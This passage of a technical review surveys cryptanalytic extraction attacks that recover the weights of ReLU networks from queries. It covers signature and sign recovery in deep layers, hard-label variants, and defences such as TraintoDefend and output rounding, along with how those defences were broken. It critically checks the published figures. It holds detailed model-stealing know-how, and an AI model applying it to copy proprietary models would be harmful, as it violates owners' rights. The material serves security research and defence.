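An attacker could exploit this variation by starting many seeds at once, stopping the slow ones and testing the first results with the sample distance check. It is hard to estimate how often this would work from one success in four tries on one layer. Running many seeds would also multiply the queries, which may matter more than time if the target's owner limits or monitors them.

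### What a benchmark should report

Foerster and colleagues argue that some earlier improvements came from unfair comparisons, in which the targets differed in training data, seeds, depth or size. They recommend that researchers report:

- the target's training data and training method;
- its layer sizes and depth, and which layer they attacked;
- results for several training seeds and several extraction seeds;
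- the software library, the hardware, the running time and the number of queries.

"Beyond Slow Signs" only partly follows this advice in its own tests. Most of its cluster results average four extraction seeds, but they cover at most two training seeds per architecture. The paper reports no variance for the 69,000 s on layer 3, which seems to come from a single run. It compares its method with the earlier sign methods only on random data, although it shows that MNIST networks are harder.

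### The 98 minutes

The result in the abstract, 98 minutes instead of at least 150, is for an MNIST network that Foerster and colleagues describe in an appendix as 784-64x2-1. It is the sum of separate averages for each layer:

| | Old time | New time | Old queries | New queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 138 min | 90 min | 9.27 million | 5.16 million |
| Layer 2 | 12 min | 8 min | 4.63 million | 3.05 million |
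| Output layer | under 1 s | under 1 s | – | – |
| Total | 150 min | 98 min | 13.90 million | 8.20 million |

Both versions leave out precision improvement, which is fair because the old version of that step did not work on MNIST. The code treats all earlier layers as correct, so the total does not come from a single attack run from start to finish, and it excludes time for repeating failed signatures or trying combinations of undecided signs.

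The faster sign method that gave the paper its title accounts for only about 2% of the 5.7 million queries saved. Cutting the tests from 200 to 15 for 128 neurons saves about 118,000 queries. The rest of the saving must come from signature recovery.

The time also depends on the training seed. The 8 minutes and 3.05 million queries for layer 2 match the faster of the two MNIST networks of this width. The slower one took 77 minutes for layer 2. If layer 1 also took 90 minutes, the total would have been about 167 minutes, longer than the old method took on the faster network.

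The abstract's count of 16,721 parameters also doesn't match a 784-64x2-1 network, which has 54,465 (50,240 in the first layer, 4,160 in the second and 65 in the output layer). No network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of equal width and one output has 16,721 parameters, since a width of 20 gives 16,141 and a width of 21 gives 16,969.

But 16,721 is exactly 12,560 + 4,096 + 65. The first number is the size of the first layer in a network with 16 neurons per hidden layer, and Foerster and colleagues list it for their 784-16x8-1 network. The second is their figure for layer 2 at width 64. It omits the 64 biases, although their figures for the other widths include biases. They most likely added the size of the first layer of one network to the sizes of the later layers of another.

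If only the parameter count is wrong, the attack recovered a network more than three times as large as the abstract states. If the 90 minutes also came from a first layer of 16 neurons, the time for width 64 could be longer. The published numbers are not enough to tell which is true. The only first layer of 16 neurons with a published time took 10,000 s (167 minutes), although it needed a similar number of queries (5.38 million).

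### How large a network can the attack recover?

On their poster, Foerster and colleagues state that fully connected ReLU networks can be extracted in polynomial time if they have only around four hidden layers with fewer than 256 neurons each. Their examples of what an attacker could steal are small healthcare models and control policies for nuclear fusion.

"Beyond Slow Signs" reports no extraction of a network with four hidden layers. The deepest hidden layer fully recovered was the third, which had 16 neurons and took 19 hours. The widest layers in the signature tests had 128 neurons, in networks with two hidden layers trained on random data. The paper's conclusion makes the narrower claim that networks with fewer than four hidden layers were quicker to extract, sometimes within one to two hours.

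The small networks in the healthcare and fusion examples may be a suitable size, but an attacker must also be able to send them millions of arbitrary inputs and read their full numerical outputs. In the NeurIPS paper's checklist, Foerster and colleagues call the setting "toy" and the models "rarely used in practice".

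## Deeper networks, weaker access and defences since 2025

In *Navigating the Deep* (June 2025), Liu and colleagues traced the 2024 attack's failure at the fourth layer to two flaws in signature recovery that do little harm in the first three layers.

### Too few independent equations

The linear system for a deeper neuron's weights has one unknown for each active neuron in the previous layer. It has a single solution only if the attacker can change those neurons' outputs independently. If an earlier layer has few active neurons, every change must pass through them, and some of the equations become redundant.

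Suppose that two neurons are active in layer 1 and three in layer 2, and that the attacker wants the weights (1, 2, 3) of a neuron in layer 3. Any input change reaches layer 2 through only two numbers, u and v. If the three active neurons there change by u, v and u + v, the layer-3 neuron changes by

1·u + 2·v + 3·(u + v) = 4u + 5v

The attacker can measure the 4 and the 5, but the weights (4, 5, 0) and (2, 3, 2) would give the same measurements. The original attack did not account for this and could return any of these solutions, so its signatures were often wrong.

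The problem grows with depth, because each additional layer may be the one with too few active neurons. In layer 4 of a 784-8x8-1 network trained on MNIST, only about 6% of the layer's critical points gave a unique solution, and the share was even lower in deeper layers.

Liu and colleagues keep all the solutions from each critical point and look for one that two points share. In the example, the first point allows (4 − t, 5 − t, t) for any t. At a second point, where other layer-1 neurons are active, the layer-2 neurons might change by u, v and u − v. That point allows (4 − s, s − 1, s) for any s, up to a common factor. Only the weights (1, 2, 3) fit both points.

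Two points can share a solution even if they belong to different neurons. The example has three equations, one per weight, and three unknowns (t, s and the common factor), and such a system nearly always has a solution. Liu and colleagues therefore merge two points only if there are more equations than unknowns. With this rule, at least 90% of the layer-4 critical points became usable. Combining points three at a time would make more of them usable but slow the attack considerably.

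### Critical points from the wrong layer

The second flaw concerns critical points of neurons beyond the layer under attack. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov had assumed that these points would almost never have matching signatures, so their attack assigned any group of three or more points with matching signatures to a neuron in the current layer.

Liu and colleagues show that two critical points of a deeper neuron match if the same neurons are active at both, from the current layer up to the deeper neuron. Suppose two active neurons in the current layer have weights (1, 2) and (3, −1), and a neuron in the next layer multiplies their outputs by 2 and 1. At every critical point with this pattern, the deeper neuron looks like a current-layer neuron with weights 2·(1, 2) + 1·(3, −1) = (5, 3).

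This is mainly a problem in narrow networks. A layer of eight neurons has at most 256 patterns of active and inactive neurons, so patterns often repeat, but a layer of 256 neurons has about 10⁷⁷ possible patterns. When Liu and colleagues collected 100,000 critical points to attack layer 4 of a 784-256x16-1 network, they found 189 groups of three or more. Only three came from deeper layers, and none of those had more than four points.

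For narrow networks, the attack filters critical points twice. The first filter uses the fact that a neuron's boundary, the set of all its critical points, can bend only where a neuron in an earlier layer switches. For each critical point, the attacker uses the layers already recovered to predict 100 other places on the same boundary, and queries the target there. One wrong prediction means an unknown neuron has bent the boundary, so the point must belong to a deeper layer. Some deeper points pass this test, so the second filter removes any group of points that is small, has many missing weights, or matches many points that failed the first test. The second filter's cut-offs are rules of thumb, and one is twice as high for width 16 as for width 8, so an attacker might have to tune them again for a new network.

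### Cheaper refinement of the weights

Foerster and colleagues had recommended skipping precision improvement because it took so long, mostly due to the search for new critical points. Liu and colleagues refine the weights using the several thousand points they have already collected at the start for their filters.

They also rescale the equations, because each recovered neuron has its own unknown scale factor and large differences between these factors magnify rounding errors. In layer 2 of one MNIST network, the largest factor was 289 times the smallest. Rescaling made the partial signatures in layer 3 of the 784-8x8-1 network about ten times as precise and raised the share of mergeable critical points from 88.9% to 96.2%.

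### Settling doubtful signs without a search

The 2024 remedy for hard neurons was to try all 2ᵏ combinations of their signs. Liu and colleagues instead combine the neuron wiggle with a linear system that Canales-Martínez and colleagues had used for the first layers. Near an input x, the output changes by

c₁y₁ + c₂y₂ + … + cₙyₙ

Here yₖ is the change in neuron k's value before the ReLU, and cₖ is the neuron's unknown effect on the output. The attacker can calculate yₖ from the neuron's signature. If the neuron is off at x, cₖ is zero. The attacker makes many small input changes, solves for all the c's, and learns which neurons are on. This gives the signs, because a neuron that is off must have a negative value at x. If its recovered weights and bias give a positive value there, the attacker flips their signs.

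A layer of n neurons needs n independent equations, but in deep layers the attacker usually has fewer. Suppose a layer has eight neurons and the attacker has five equations. The attacker looks for an input at which the wiggle results imply that at least three neurons are off. They set c to zero for the three with the highest confidence and solve the equations for the other five, so they don't need the wiggle for the more doubtful neurons.

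The attacker can also get more equations from nearby regions of the input space. The c's depend only on which neurons are active in the current and later layers, so they stay the same when a neuron in an earlier layer switches on or off. But the switch lets the attacker move the layer in new directions. In layers 4, 5 and 8 of the 784-8x8-1 network, this gave enough equations to make the wiggle unnecessary.

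The combined method found every sign in that network. It also found every sign in layers 2 to 8 of the CIFAR-10 network with 256 neurons per layer, where the wiggle alone made 15 mistakes. Both tests assumed correct signatures and correct earlier layers. On the larger network, the method had to rely on some neurons with a confidence of only about 0.6.

The method still relies on the wiggle to classify the removed neurons correctly. *Normal Alignment* points out that if the wiggle classifies an active neuron as off with high confidence, the attacker deletes a nonzero term and the remaining equations give wrong answers. The 2024 experiment with closely clustered neurons produced such errors.

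### Measuring a partial copy

Even the improved attack misses some weights, but many of these never influence the output within the search space, because no input there activates both of the neurons they connect. Liu and colleagues call a weight effective if at least one input does. Their search space is a box in which every input coordinate runs from −1,000 to 1,000.

They also use random inputs to estimate coverage, the share of the box on which the output does not depend on any missing weight. Images fill only a tiny part of the box, so coverage does not measure how often the copy would agree with the original on real images.

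Missing a few weights can greatly reduce coverage. When Liu and colleagues attacked each layer of the 784-8x8-1 network separately, they recovered 99.7% of the effective weights, missing only 19, but coverage was 74%. The overall percentage overstates the attack's success because the first layer, which is the easiest to recover, holds 6,272 of the network's 6,728 weights.

Eight of the 19 weights were unreachable. For each of these, the neuron on the sending side is off at every critical point of the neuron on the receiving side, so the weight never appears in the measurements, although other inputs activate both neurons. Doubling the critical points from 3,000 to 6,000 left these eight missing and raised coverage by less than one percentage point. In a 784-16x8-1 network with no unreachable weights, the same change raised coverage from 71% to 80%.

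### How deep the attack now reaches

On the 784-16x8-1 architecture, where the 2024 attack had failed, Liu and colleagues recovered at least 93% of the effective weights in every layer after the third. Layer 4 took 40 minutes, whereas the 2024 attack had not finished it in 36 hours. As in the 2024 tests, the attacker already knew all earlier layers and did not have to recover them.

The end-to-end attack has to use its own results for the earlier layers. It reached the output of two networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons:

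| | CIFAR-10 network | MNIST network |
|---|---|---|
| Effective weights recovered | 99.90% | 99.68% |
| Coverage | 73.5% | 74.8% |
| Time for signatures | 19 h 18 min | 1 h 43 min |
| Time for signs | 13 min | 4 min |
| Queries for signatures | 718 million | 182 million |
| Queries for signs | 215 million | 114 million |

On about three quarters of the box, the relative output error was at most 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ for the CIFAR-10 network and 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ for the MNIST network. A single weight can account for much of the missing coverage. In layer 7 of the MNIST network, for example, one unreachable weight affects 11% of inputs.

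Recovering the signs took only 1% of the time but 23% of the queries on the CIFAR-10 network, and 39% of the queries on the MNIST network. In layer 7 of the CIFAR-10 network, the signs needed more queries than the signatures. Sign recovery had taken little time and few queries in 2024, when Foerster and colleagues left the doubtful signs undecided. Settling every sign makes this step a substantial cost again for an attacker who pays per query.

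The end-to-end attack on the 784-16x8-1 network failed at layer 7, where it found only 12 of 16 signatures, with low precision. The share of effective weights recovered fell from 99.6% in layer 4 to 76% in layer 7. Liu and colleagues identify rounding errors as the main remaining obstacle to end-to-end attacks.

The advance is therefore in depth rather than size. Even the CIFAR-10 network has only about 25,000 weights, a quarter of the number in the largest single-hidden-layer network recovered in 2020. At width 256, deeper layers cause little confusion, but comparing all the critical points takes too much computation. Only about 12% of the 100,000 points collected for layer 4 belonged to that layer. Liu and colleagues can raise this share to about 26% by discarding signatures whose weights vary unusually widely. They calculate that this would make the comparisons about five times faster,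 but hardware limits prevented them from measuring the speedup.

### Attacks that see only the predicted label

Most classifiers on the internet do not return their raw outputs. The polynomial-time attack that Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues presented at Eurocrypt 2025 needs only hard labels, meaning the predicted classes. It follows the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. This surface is flat until a neuron switches on or off, and then it bends. Several bends caused by the same neuron reveal its signature. To find the neuron's sign, the attacker moves along the surface in both directions from a bend and notes on which side a neuron in a later layer switches sooner. In the experiments on trained networks, the program read the directions of the surface and the states of the neurons from inside the model.

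Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) objected in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that the attack assumes every neuron's bends are reasonably easy to find. In the trained networks they tested, some neurons were almost always active, and the number of queries needed to see one switch off grew exponentially with depth. Leaving out a neuron that is always on stops the attack, because that neuron feeds the next layer, though one that is always off can be ignored. They proposed recovering the always-on neuron's weights from the bends of neurons in the next layer. The resulting copy is correct as long as the neuron stays on.

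The same researchers later built an attack that uses only labels. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) extracted networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They compare the surface's directions on the two sides of bends they have already found, rather than walking along the surface. A neuron's weights influence the direction only on its active side. About 50 bends per neuron are usually enough, and using them requires no extra queries. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 Gaussian noise inputs, but this figure does not measure agreement on images.

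*Normal Alignment* uses a similar comparison and adds the linear system of Liu and colleagues. Given the signatures and the earlier layers, it found all 512 signs in a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 64 neurons. An attacker using the 2025 walking method instead would still have had to try 2⁵² combinations of signs.

### Other architectures and larger networks

An attacker does not need to know the layer widths in advance. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, the attacker guesses a width and raises the guess one neuron at a time. If the guess is three too high, the next layer's signatures end in three zeros. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers convolutional networks, which apply the same small grid of weights across an image. There, the attacker works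 out the size and spacing of the grid from the positions of the nonzero weights.

Other activation functions can help the attacker. Leaky ReLU, like PReLU, lets negative values through at a reduced slope. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) recovered 51 to 57 neurons in the deepest hidden layer of their largest synthetic Leaky ReLU network, but none in the ReLU version. This fits the first diagnosis of Liu and colleagues, since a Leaky ReLU neuron never stops passing on changes. But the advantage did not hold for every layer and architecture. The attack also had access to the target's internal values.

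The largest layers recovered so far belong to a 3072-256x3-64-10 network. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) found the signatures of its first layer, which has 786,432 weights, and of 238 of the 256 neurons in its second. Their method grouped 2,000 critical points in one minute, which would have taken the Eurocrypt 2025 method 847 hours. However, they used the model's internal gradients to find those points. Using labels alone, they recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier. Those layers have about 2,550 weights.

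Low-precision arithmetic is another barrier. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) combines all of a network's outputs to estimate each signature, which reduces the error most clearly when the target computes in 32-bit arithmetic. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) still rules out the polynomial-time attacks for its targets, larger convolutional networks running in 16-bit arithmetic.

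### Defences

TraintoDefend, which Kurian and Aysu presented at NeurIPS 2025, was the first defence designed against these attacks. During training, it penalises differences between the weights of selected pairs of neurons. Similar neurons should then switch together, so that the attacker measures a mixture of their weights. Since the attacks work layer by layer, protecting the first layer should be enough. Existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours.

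*Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* found that the neurons switch separately when the attacker takes small steps. Across six protected MNIST networks, no test step of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ or less switched two first-layer neurons at once. The measurements were sound, but the attack grouped them wrongly because its rule accepts two signatures as a match if about ten of their 784 weights agree, and similar neurons easily meet that standard. In a protected layer of 64 neurons, the rule put all 64 in one group.

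The repair compares all the weights that two signatures share, using a single scale factor, and checks that the biases agree under the same factor. This raised the recovery of first-layer signatures from 0% to 100% in all six networks, with relative errors of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷. The experiments did not go on to recover signs or later layers.

Foerster and colleagues showed that the wiggle can also give wrong signs when neurons have similar weights, so similar weights might still protect the signs. This protection is probably weak in the first layer, because an attacker who controls all 784 inputs has enough equations to find the signs of 64 neurons without the wiggle, although nearly equal weights make the solution more sensitive to rounding.

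A simpler defence is to round the outputs, which hides the small differences that the attacker measures. An attacker can respond by taking larger steps, so that the differences exceed the rounding error. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) tested this on a network with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. With outputs rounded to four decimal places, the score for recovering weight directions rose from 0.33 with a step of 0.01 to 0.92 with a step of 0.30. Noman and colleagues also recovered models despite rounding, by measuring slopes over longer intervals. In a ReLU network, the distance to the next neuron's boundary limits the step size, so coarser rounding should still make narrow regions harder to measure.
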